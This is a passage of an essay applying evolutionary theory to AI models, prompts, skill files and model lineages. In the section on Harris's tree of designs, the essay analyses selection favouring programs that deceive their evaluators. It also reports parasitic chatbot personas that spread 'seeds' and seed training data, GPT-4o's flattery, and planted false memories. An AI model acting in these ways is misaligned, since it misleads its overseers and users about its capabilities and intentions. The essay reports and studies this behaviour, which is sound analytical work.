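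The same test works on AI models. A change to one number in the developer's stored weights appears in every instance that later loads the file, but damage to one running instance's conversation does not carry over to the next instance. The stored file therefore corresponds to the germ line and the running instances to the body, and an instance that performs very well changes the file no more than one that fails.

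Instances have even less scope for evolution through their weights than body cells have through their genes. Body cells mutate as they divide, so selection can act among them during an animal's life, as it does in the immune system. Immune cells that recognise an invader multiply with new mutations, and the ones that recognise it best multiply most. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives this as a prominent example of adaptation inside one organism. The animal can gain long-term immunity, but its germ line doesn't change. Similarly, when an operator notices that instances do better with a certain prompt and starts more of them, the mix of running instances changes but the weights don't.

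### Transcripts that train the next model

What running instances write can affect the weights of the next model if the developer trains that model on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that instances of one model make 1,000 attempts at programming tasks. The instance tests its program before finishing in 300 of them, and 60% of these succeed. Of the other 700, 30% succeed. The developer keeps the transcripts of the successful attempts, 180 with a test and 210 without, and trains the next model on them.

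Testing appeared in 30% of the attempts and appears in 46% of the training transcripts. If a transcript's fitness is the number of times it enters the training data, the selection term is +16 percentage points. Training doesn't reproduce its examples perfectly, and if the next model tests its programs in 40% of attempts, the transmission term is −6 percentage points. All the attempts used the same weights, so the differences that selection acted on came from the prompts and from the randomness in how a model chooses each word. Those differences still change the next model's weights. The process looks more like breeding than natural selection because the developer decides what counts as success.

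How much passes through this channel depends on the training. Hintze had a small ready-made model teach its genome text and some of its knowledge to a child model, using samples of the parent's output. The child reproduced the genome almost exactly but acquired only part of the knowledge. The process took billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and days of computing.

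Text written by instances can also influence later weights without a developer selecting it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) collects material from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, with personal information removed and spam filtered out so that other researchers can reuse the data, including for fine-tuning. When someone fine-tunes a model on this data, the agents' text influences the new weights whether or not those agents had succeeded at anything.

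### Prompts, notes and skill files

Instances that share the same weights differ in the text they run on. A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator places before any user's message. A memory file holds notes an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. A skill file describes how to do a kind of task, and an agent loads it when that task comes up. A handover note is a summary that one instance leaves for the instance that will continue its work. All four can be copied exactly or with changes, and they change the behavior of later instances that receive them. In Hull's terms, the text is the replicator and the instance that runs on it is the interactor. On this view, an instance's fitness is the number of later instances that start with its text.

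OpenClaw, a widely used program for running agents, keeps such text in separate files. *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026) describes files for memory and skills, and one called SOUL.md that sets out the principles an agent should follow. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that agents on Moltbook behave mainly as their SOUL.md file directs and respond little to other agents. If the operator allows it, an agent can edit its own SOUL.md, and in some recorded cases an agent's personality drifted as a result.

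Moltbook shows that inheritance can fail even when agents constantly read one another's posts. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About* (2026), the posts enter only an agent's temporary context and never its lasting memory, so the agent reads them on each visit as if for the first time. The posts varied, and some received many more upvotes and comments than others, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (2026) found that agents' later posts did not shift towards their own more successful earlier ones.

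### Notes changed during an agent's life

If a deer learned an escape route and her fawns were born knowing it, biologists would call the inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that parents pass on what they acquire in life. Researchers who evolve robots by computer give the term a precise meaning. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), each robot starts with controller settings and improves them by learning. Its offspring receive the settings stored in the parent's genotype before learning under Darwinian inheritance, but receive what the parent learned under Lamarckian inheritance. In one Lamarckian version, they receive the parent's eight best attempts.

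By this definition, an agent that starts from its predecessor's finished notes inherits in a Lamarckian way, and one that starts from the original prompt and an empty memory doesn't. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term to agent memory and adds that the notes arrive without recombination or dilution. Unlike a deer, which gets half her genes from each parent, an agent can receive every note, including private details about its predecessor's users and any false memory an attacker planted.

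One can reasonably object to the label, because the notes are part of the germ line by Weismann's test. A change to them reappears in the next instance, while a thought the agent never saves is lost. On that reading, an agent that edits its notes is mutating a replicator, and the mutation is unusual only in being directed. The better description depends on whether one counts the agent or the notes as the parent.

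The Price equation gives the same answer either way, as long as one measures parents and offspring at the same stage of life. Anything an agent learns and passes on counts as a difference between parent and offspring, so it belongs to the transmission term. In Darwinian models that term usually represents copying errors, which are at least as likely to do harm as good. For these agents it can be large and push steadily in one direction.

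Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out the consequences in a model where two lineages face a changed environment. One already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, *p*. The other starts with behaviour *f* and closes a fixed fraction *λ* of the gap in each generation:

*f′ = f + λ(p − f)*

If *p* is 0.9, *f* starts at 0.5 and *λ* is 0.25, the second lineage moves to 0.6, then 0.675, then about 0.73. It would do so even if the first lineage didn't exist. There would then be no variation for selection to act on, but the average would still rise because of the transmission term. Without learning, a population with no well-adapted members stays where it is.

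When both lineages are present, selection initially favours the first, but its effect weakens as the second catches up. Lo and Zhao show that the long-run speed of adaptation in this model depends only on *λ*, not on the first lineage's original advantage. A population of agents that improves from one generation to the next may therefore be improving almost entirely by learning, so the improvement alone is poor evidence of selection.

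The formula assumes that learning goes in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also consider agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that score best against a mistaken target. The more variants these agents generate, the sooner they reach the wrong behaviour. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, perhaps slowly, but until it does, the two terms of the Price equation act in opposite directions.

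Agents can also have several sources of inheritance. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a system called OurArk in which a new agent receives a copy of its parent's code once, at birth. Later it can ask the parent for recent changes and adopt those that pass its own tests, and it can learn published skills from any agent it trusts. OurArk records the birth copy as ancestry and the learned skills as adaptation. Without such a rule, it would soon be hard to tell which agent was the parent of another.

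### An arithmetic market with twenty agents

Researchers can directly test whether selection on text alone can change how agents behave. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents on a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which were also the only thing they could pass on. To create the starting prompts, the researchers had the same model rewrite a two-sentence prompt about answering arithmetic questions, once for each agent.

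A run lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same problem, the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. An agent began with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for submitting any answer, and went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents had no memory and received no feedback, and the researchers did not tell them or the model that rewrote the prompts how payment worked, so none of them could plan for the market.

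In the first market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the second, wrong answers were free and each output token cost one unit. An agent made money in the first market only if it was right more than 80% of the time, and in the second only if it used fewer than 100 tokens per answer. The starting populations got 37% of answers right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical agent in either market was on course to go bankrupt in about five rounds. A third, neutral condition had no money, and in each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each condition ten times.

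| Average over ten runs | Accuracy pays | Tokens cost money | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round to last | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages surviving, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The neutral condition controls for the possibility that rewriting a prompt may itself change behaviour in a consistent direction. For example, a model asked to vary an instruction might tend to add advice about working carefully, which would raise accuracy even if no agent ever went bankrupt. In the neutral condition, an agent's chance of leaving copies does not depend on its prompt, so the selection term is zero on average and a consistent trend across runs must come from transmission.

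Accuracy did rise there, from 38% to 67%. The rise is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.039) but not after correction for the paper's twelve tests (*p* = 0.117). Pilgrim and colleagues call it not significant but don't rule out some mutation bias. A 29-point rise seems more likely to be a real bias that ten runs were too few to confirm than a chance result.

The better comparison is between the markets and the neutral condition in the last round, when agents in the neutral condition had 67% accuracy. Agents in the token market ended at 10%, so selection there overcame any bias from rewriting. Agents in the accuracy market ended at 94%, also a significant difference from neutral, though rewriting may explain part of their rise from 37%. Their token use was not distinguishable from the neutral level. Subtracting the neutral result doesn't measure selection exactly, because the accuracy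 market replaced only about 19 agents per run and the neutral condition about 48. Prompts in the accuracy market were therefore rewritten fewer times, which gave the bias less chance to build up. An earlier experiment on cooperation among language-model agents had no neutral condition, and its designers acknowledged that mutation bias might explain their results.

In the neutral condition, which removed agents at random, drift alone left an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts with descendants at the end. The token market replaced agents at nearly the same rate, but an average of only 1.3 founding lineages survived, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from one founder.

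Nobody in the token market paid or charged for accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because it was correlated with token use. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about as strong within each condition, so it comes from the model and not from selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets these problems right more often when it writes out its working. Careful agents wrote more and went broke, and their prompts disappeared. By the last rounds, the surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Biologists call such traits correlated, and they often find that selection on one changes the other.

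Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as showing that certain conditions are sufficient, not how often those conditions hold elsewhere. The researchers wrote the rules for bankruptcy and for copying. They used one model and one kind of task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting. The agents never dealt with one another. Most importantly, the token market had no customers who could leave, so an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten still received 100 units per answer. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems pay for tokens, and that in some fields nobody checks the answers. Where someone does check, these agents would presumably lose their work quickly. A market that charges for both errors and tokens would be closer to real conditions, but they leave that to future work.

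### Skill files on GitHub

Skill files are the best-documented case of text spreading among deployed agents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, and an agent decides whether to load it by comparing the task with a short description at the top of the file. Developers mostly share skills by copying the folders between project repositories on GitHub. In July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) counted 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public repositories.

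Lewontin's first condition, variation, clearly holds, since those files had 1.9 million distinct contents. Much of the variation is deliberate. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,126 cases in which someone had modified a published skill. They found that people had rewritten procedures, changed descriptions so that agents would find the skills, and translated skills for other tools and languages.

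Skills are also inherited with high fidelity. Half the files in GitSkills were byte-for-byte copies of another file. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,709 skills in working projects to originals in a public registry and found that 70% of the pairs were nearly identical. Developers left 53% of the skills unmodified after adopting them. Copies also tend to stay separate from their source, as offspring do. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) found that only 21% of copies followed a later edit of the original.

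The third condition is the difficult one. Seddik used the dated history of each file to reconstruct 2.2 million adoptions, meaning cases of a repository acquiring a skill, and worked out which repositories had probably copied from which. Most adoptions led to no further copies, and a few repositories were the source of nearly all the copies. One skill, for web design, reached 972 adopters over 12 generations of copying. So skills differ enormously in fitness, if fitness is the number of later adoptions. It is unclear whether the successful ones spread because of anything in their text.

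Developers usually copy whole collections of skills rather than single ones, and they prefer collections that others have already copied. A poor skill in a popular collection gets copied along with the good ones, much as a useless gene spreads in animals that thrive for other reasons. If we treat each collection as a group, its members nearly all have the same fitness, so most of the covariance between trait and success must lie between collections. *SkillsVote* (2026) adds that a skill's popularity doesn't reveal how well it works when an agent runs it. When a bad skill makes an agent fail, the failure affects the skill's spread only if a developer notices and removes the skill or stops sharing it.

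Some evidence suggests that a skill's content affects its spread. Seddik flagged skills that include executable programs, approve the use of tools in advance or instruct agents to take risky actions. These reached fewer repositories than they would have if the flags had been assigned at random (28.6% against 41.1%). But modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. Owners' edits added and removed such abilities about equally often, and the gain came from replacing one version of a skill with another. This is roughly what selection among versions without biased mutation would produce, although it doesn't show why people preferred the versions they switched to. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of adaptations add security-sensitive content, but when Seddik compared adaptations with the exact versions copied, most of those lines replaced others of the same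 kind.

Parentage is also uncertain. For 1,534 folders, the software that installed the skill had recorded its source. Seddik's dates agreed with these records 95% of the time, but the method identified the right source only 27% of the time, because it tends to attribute skills to a large catalogue that already held them. About half of the later adoptions of high-risk skills involved new skills, which had no parent in the earlier population.

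Personas make a weaker case. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT 4o. Many of these personas wrote about spirals and recursion, and their users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, and they worked about half the time. Some users also posted long manifestos intended to enter the training data of future models.

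The seeds vary and have some power to reproduce a persona, but nobody counted how many chats each one started, so their fitness is unknown. The shared model is a simpler explanation for much of the resemblance between personas, since users who loaded the same weights could have met similar ones without copying a seed. Lopez found almost no such personas before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, days after an update to 4o, and thinks 4o is nearly alone in producing them unprompted.

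*Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied and that the persona is only its symptom. A friendly persona could then belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. The essay predicts that strains will diverge according to how they spread, and that those that depend on a long relationship with one user will do less harm than those that spread through public posts. It adds that if the personas still all look alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

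## Model lineages and their descendants

A prompt can spread from instance to instance without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and every copy of the fine-tuned model inherits the change. So a model can have descendants whose weights differ from its own, which an instance normally can't. People make new models from old ones in several ways, some of which pass on far more of the old model than others.

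### What passes from parent to offspring

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights very little. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of compact model storage, compared the individual weights of fine-tuned models with those of their bases. Most of the differences were zero or close to it, whereas models from different bases differed widely. Models from the same base can be so alike that ordinary measures don't separate them. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared variants trained further from one base in different ways. Measures based on the magnitude of the weights gave scores near 1 throughout, and only a measure of direction distinguished the variants.

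A model's weights keep a trace of the random numbers that a developer sets them to before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found this trace in five descendants of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, after further training on 5 million to 500 billion tokens of text. Two models that started from different random numbers didn't register as relatives, even though they had learned from the same text in the same order. If the trace has little effect on a model's performance, selection neither spreads nor removes it, which makes it the sort of marker biologists like to use for tracing ancestry.

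Fine-tuned models also inherit some of what their parent learned. A model predicts its training text unusually well, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) shows that its fine-tuned children inherit this tendency, which makes it possible to reconstruct family trees without access to any weights. In the image-recognition tests of *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), the resemblance to the parent fell with each round of fine-tuning but lasted for several generations.

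The parent's weights also come with a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens that different tokenizers need for the same articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The tokenizer of Pythia, an open model family from 2023, needs ten times as many for Amharic as for English, and anyone who fine-tunes Pythia for Ethiopian users starts with that disadvantage. Câmara founded a company that develops competing models and declares the conflict of interest, but the tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

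An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a computer combines with the base model's weights when running the model. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 16 million entries. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, represents the change to such a table as the product of two smaller tables, say 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, which together have 128,000 entries, or 0.8% as many. The base file doesn't change, so nothing is lost in copying, but the adapter is useless without its parent model. Quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, instead produces a complete offspring that is slightly less precise.

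Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If a weight is 0.4 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.5 in the child. Many naturalists of Darwin's time thought heredity worked like this, which was a serious problem for his theory. If parents pair at random and every child is the average of the two, the variance halves each generation, and selection soon has little variation to act on. Organisms keep their variation because a child receives whole genes from each parent. Some merges are more like this, taking entire layers from one model or the other. Merging also tends to work best between models that share a base, so the parents are often siblings or cousins.

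| Way of making the new model | Weights it takes over | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | All, rounded | One |
| Adapter | All, unchanged, with a small file added | One, which it needs in order to run |
| Fine-tuning | All, then adjusted slightly | One |
| Merging | An average or a selection | Two or more |
| Training from scratch | None | None, if only weights count |

A successor trained from scratch begins with new random weights, but it may reuse much of its predecessor's training text, code and methods and, through distillation, learn from some of its output. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it takes that model's weights, not if it merely shares its architecture or code. By that rule Llama 3, which Meta trained from scratch, isn't descended from Llama 2. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead measures the distances between models by how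 they function. It builds a tree from these distances by neighbour joining, a standard method for evolutionary trees in biology. The tree recovered the progression from Llama 2 to Llama 3 without release dates. Its branches were longer for the Qwen and Gemma families than for Llama, which suggests that those two families change faster.

The test that distinguishes germ line from body, whether a change to the parent would reappear in the offspring, also helps with models. If someone had altered Llama 2's weights, later fine-tunes of Llama 2 would have inherited the alteration, but Llama 3 would not have. A change to Meta's training recipe could have affected both Llama 2 and Llama 3. It seems best to call Llama 3 a descendant of Meta's recipe and a relative of Llama 2, and to keep "model lineage" for models that share weights. Because the recipe belongs to the developer, the old model does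 not reproduce when a company trains a successor from scratch.

### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of machine-learning models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected its records of 1.86 million models. Many records name the model's parent, so they could assemble family trees. One fairly small tree starts from a Granite model by IBM and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

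Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata, a short record of its licence, languages, task and other tags, as its DNA. They turned each record into a list of term counts, with rare terms weighted more heavily, and measured the similarity of two records by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A cosine of 1 means the same mixture of terms, and 0 means no terms in common. They compared models only within fine-tuning trees, because merges would have given some children two parents, and because quantised models and adapters seldom have offspring, which makes most of them dead-end replicators in Dawkins's terms.

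Related models were much more alike than pairs drawn at random, and similarity declined with distance in the tree. But siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has ten tags, and two of them change in each of its two children. If the changes are random, each child shares eight tags with the parent, but the children share only about 6.4 with each other, because a given tag survives in both with probability 0.8 × 0.8. If the same two changes occur in both children, each shares eight tags with the parent and all ten with its sibling.

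Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different licences in 15% of 320,065 pairs. They ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if changes were random. The order starts mostly with restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and ends with permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly list only English. Their model cards, as Hugging Face calls a model's documentation, are about half as long, and about 30% of derived models have a card labelled as automatically generated.

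These changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. If a model's fitness is its number of recorded children, an average over all parent–child pairs weights each parent by its fitness, as that term requires. For model cards, one can also estimate the selection term. Cards shrink by about 5,000 characters from parent to child, and halve, so parents' cards must average about 10,000 characters and children's about 5,000. The average over all cards on the site is about 3,600. The selection term is the difference between the parents' average, which counts each parent once per child, and the site average, or about 6,400 characters. The transmission term is about −5,000. These estimates are crude because a few enormous cards (the longest has 18 million characters) distort the averages. Long documentation may also not be the reason these models have more descendants, since large companies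 write long cards and also make the models that people most want to fine-tune.

Laufer and colleagues attribute the drifts to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. They may well be right, but a pressure that leads most people to edit a model in the same way isn't selection, because it would operate even if every model had the same number of children.

The larger reservation is that the "genes" are metadata and model cards. Laufer and colleagues call these a metaphor for DNA and say they didn't analyse the weights. Someone can change a licence tag without changing the weights, and an English tag on the child of a multilingual model may mean only that its maker tested it in English. Some of the drift could also come from changes to the website's forms and templates. The trees depend on what uploaders declare, and models of different sizes from one developer, such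 as two members of the Qwen1.5 series, count as separate families.

### Inherited behaviour

Descendant models could inherit behaviour much more or much less faithfully than they inherit labels. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard notice warning that a model's safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to its derivatives, so anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model should test the result again.

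Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurement over many generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. This model then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter removed every continuation that contained words. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the remaining sequences, and that copy wrote the sequences for the next generation. They repeated this process for ten generations in three separate lineages. Only the first model in each lineage was fine-tuned on text containing the word "owl".

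The first models mentioned owls in every test answer. Averaged over the lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation after them and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen model, which had none of this training, did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. Nothing in the experiment rewarded or punished a preference for owls, and each model had one successor, so the whole decline is a transmission effect. The trait was still clearly heritable, and it passed through data that contained nothing about owls.

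Vo and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. The owl training had shifted the first models' activations in a consistent direction, and the tenth generation still had about 58% of that shift. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the shift remained on all 20 test prompts. Adding a tenth-generation model's own shift to the original model made the original mention owls in about 19% of answers without any system prompt. In biological terms, the models carried the trait without expressing it, so someone testing only their behaviour would have concluded that it had died out.

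This is a small experiment on one harmless trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the rates don't represent a typical chain. They used adapters, and other researchers have found that the effect vanishes when training adjusts all the weights. Every generation restarted from the original Qwen model, so the trait passed through text rather than weights. But kinship mattered in earlier experiments with number sequences, where this kind of transmission needed a teacher and a student that shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

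### Harris's tree of designs

Fine-tuned models are near-copies of their parents, but in Harris's theory of self-designing AIs, a program's successors need not resemble it closely. He represents the possible designs as a tree in which each program branches to the successors it might design, each with some probability, and branches never rejoin. Fitness is the computing power that people allot to a program's descendants, so a program with fitness 2 that designs X with probability 3/4 and Y otherwise turns one unit of computing power into 1.5 units running X and 0.5 running Y.

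What matters in the long run is how well the descendants do. Let *Z(s)* be the computing power devoted to a program's descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit. The lineage exponent is

*g = lim Z(s)^(1/s)* as *s* grows without limit

or the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but designs only successors with fitness 1, while B and all its successors have fitness 2. After one generation A's lineage is ahead by 3 units to 2. After two it is behind by 3 to 4, and after ten by 3 to 1,024. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below that of the original program dwindles to a negligible share, however well it does at first. The trait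 that succeeds is a talent for designing successors that design good successors, and a test of the program's own abilities could miss it.

None of this makes fitness rise, since a line of programs can still get steadily worse. Harris points out that a temporary fall may even be necessary for long-term success. To guarantee improvement, he combines the upper limit on fitness with a condition he calls locking, under which every program has a probability of at least *η* of producing a copy of itself that only ever copies itself.

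Suppose the highest fitness that programs can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, is 2, and *η* is 0.1. Eventually a program with a fitness such as 1.95 appears, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation. Divide the population into locked copies with fitness above 1.9 and everything else. A program in the second group either has fitness of 1.9 or less, or has at least a tenth of its offspring in the first group, which leaves at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for its own. So the second group can't multiply by more than 1.9, and the first group overtakes it. The same argument works for any dividing line between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

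By then almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which no longer design anything new. The proof also needs the upper limit on fitness. If fitness can grow indefinitely, each new fittest program may outgrow all earlier locked copies and leave many offspring with zero fitness, so such programs can keep making up a large part of the population. A weaker condition, under which every program has a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, allows average fitness to oscillate forever. Developers do something a little like locking when they keep old weights and return to them if a successor disappoints, though they do so by choice.

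Harris divides a program's fitness into two parts, one that comes from real capability and one that comes from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that the two parts add up and that programs pass them on independently. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the maximum fitness is 12, and only a program with the most of both reaches it. Under locking, average fitness must approach 12, so both parts must approach their maximum. If an honest lineage with fitness 10 and a deceptive one with fitness 12 start at equal size, the honest lineage is 16% as large as the deceptive one after ten generations.

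The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. If deception took effort away from useful work, or if evaluators caught it often enough to cut a program's allocation, the best total might include little or no deception. Harris suggests allotting computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the measure, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. Harris leaves out merging and the reuse of older systems, so the theory doesn't cover lineages whose branches rejoin, as many on Hugging Face do.

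### Shared fate

The instances of a model load the same weights and often run on the same infrastructure, so a single fault or decision can stop all of them. This changes how one should average their success. Suppose a lineage triples in half of its generations and falls to a quarter of its size in the rest. The average of 3 and 0.25 is about 1.63, which looks like rapid growth. But growth factors multiply. A good generation followed by a bad one turns 1,000 instances into 3,000 and then into 750. The right average is the geometric mean,

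*√(3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.87*

so the lineage shrinks by about 13% a generation. After ten generations, five of each kind, 237 instances remain. If good and bad luck struck each instance separately, about half would do well in every generation, the population would really grow by 1.63 each time, and the 1,000 would become roughly 128,000.

Over many generations, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use this to ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people at some cost to themselves. (They measure instances in units of computing power, and a lineage may share only a training recipe.) In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shock that hits the whole lineage, after which instances need restoring. In normal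 times an instance that helps people gives up a fraction *c* of its growth. In the simplest case, people restore only instances that helped, and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share *f* of instances help, expected log growth is

*p log(fh) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))*

where *h* is the number of instances that people restore for each helpful one and *m* is normal growth. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf)*, and this simplifies to *f = p/c*. With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, the best lineage has a fifth of its instances helping. A lineage in which none help grows faster in every normal generation and vanishes in the first shock.

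Helping is a form of insurance for the lineage, so selection favours it only if people restore helpful instances more often than unhelpful ones and the lineage is much worse than people at restoring itself. At the illustrative values of *p* and *c* used here, it must be less than about a fifth as good. Both conditions look demanding. A company whose servers fail will probably restart everything its customers pay for, and whether that rewards helpfulness to people in general depends on what the customers want.

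### When a model dies

Unlike a dead deer, a model that nobody runs can be run again years later if someone has kept the weights, so whether it has survived depends on what one counts. On Hugging Face, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most children in the data of Laufer and colleagues, but the most downloaded model is a classifier that detects explicit images. Which model is fittest therefore depends on whether one measures fitness by children or by downloads.

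The history of OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how far the possible measures can diverge. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that, for the time being, it was not changing the service through which other companies' software uses its models. GPT-4o remained available outside ChatGPT after both removals.

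It could return in August 2025 only because its weights still existed, much as a plant that has vanished from a meadow can come back from seeds in the soil. But OpenAI alone held the weights, so a single decision could end every conversation with the model in ChatGPT at once. The developer of an open model can delete its page, but people who have downloaded the file can keep running and fine-tuning it.

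GPT-4o may also have made its successors warmer. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that some subscribers had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In one 2025 update, that warmth had turned into open flattery. If the newer models are warmer because of GPT-4o, they inherited the trait through customers' complaints and OpenAI's response to them, whether or not they also inherited any of its weights. The Price equation would count this as transmission if GPT-4o is the parent of the later models. Otherwise, the trait came from outside the lineage.

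## Variants chosen by a developer: breeding or natural selection

Developers usually make many candidates for a new model, varying the training data, the fine-tuning or the instructions, then test them and abandon most. The candidates differ, the developer copies one or two of them to millions of users, and each copy resembles the candidate it came from, so Lewontin's conditions hold, as they do when a farmer chooses a bull for breeding. Philosophers and biologists disagree about which traits this selection will favour in AI, and much of the disagreement is about whether it works more like breeding or natural selection.

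### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, and companies advertise high ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Some of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. When the researchers entered identical copies of one model, the copies received different scores, so part of any variant's lead is luck.

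Animal breeders have an equation for how much of a lead lasts:

*R = h²S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents are above their population's average, *h²* is the heritability of the trait, from 0 to 1, and *R* is how far their offspring are above the same average. If a variant scores 20 points above the average candidate, and half the variance in scores is noise from who happened to vote, then *h²* is 0.5 and the variant should keep a lead of about 10 points.

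A variant's score is its real quality plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to quality, the covariance of quality and score equals the variance of quality. So the slope that best predicts quality from score is the variance of quality divided by the variance of scores, which is a half in this case. The released model is the offspring, and a new set of voters measures it. Its weights are identical to those of the variant that won the test, but the noise in the winning score doesn't carry over. In the Price equation, the selection term is +20 and the transmission term is −10, even though the copying was perfect.

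If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer who tests 27 variants should expect the best one to score about 20 points above the mean. The next table covers other numbers of variants and votes.

| Variants | Votes for each | Noise, as a share of variance | Winner's average lead in the test | Lead that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | as in the example | 50% | 20.0 | 10.0 |
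| 100 | as in the example | 50% | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| 27 | four times as many | 20% | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| 27 identical copies | as in the example | 100% | 14.1 | 0 |

Collecting four times as many votes improves the released model about as much as testing nearly four times as many variants. But a developer that mainly wants a high place on the leaderboard would rather test more variants, because the public sees the winning variant's lead in the test, not how much of that lead lasts. A company that entered 27 identical copies of a model and published the best score would look 14 points better than a rival that entered the same model once.

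Choosing by score also favours any traits that accompany a high score, just as charging for tokens made Pilgrim's agents less accurate. If leaderboard voters prefer the friendlier of two answers and the developer keeps the variant with the most votes, friendliness will spread, even though the voters aren't trying to breed friendly models. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin called this "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed merely by favouring certain animals. He placed it between the "methodical" selection of a deliberate breeder and natural selection.

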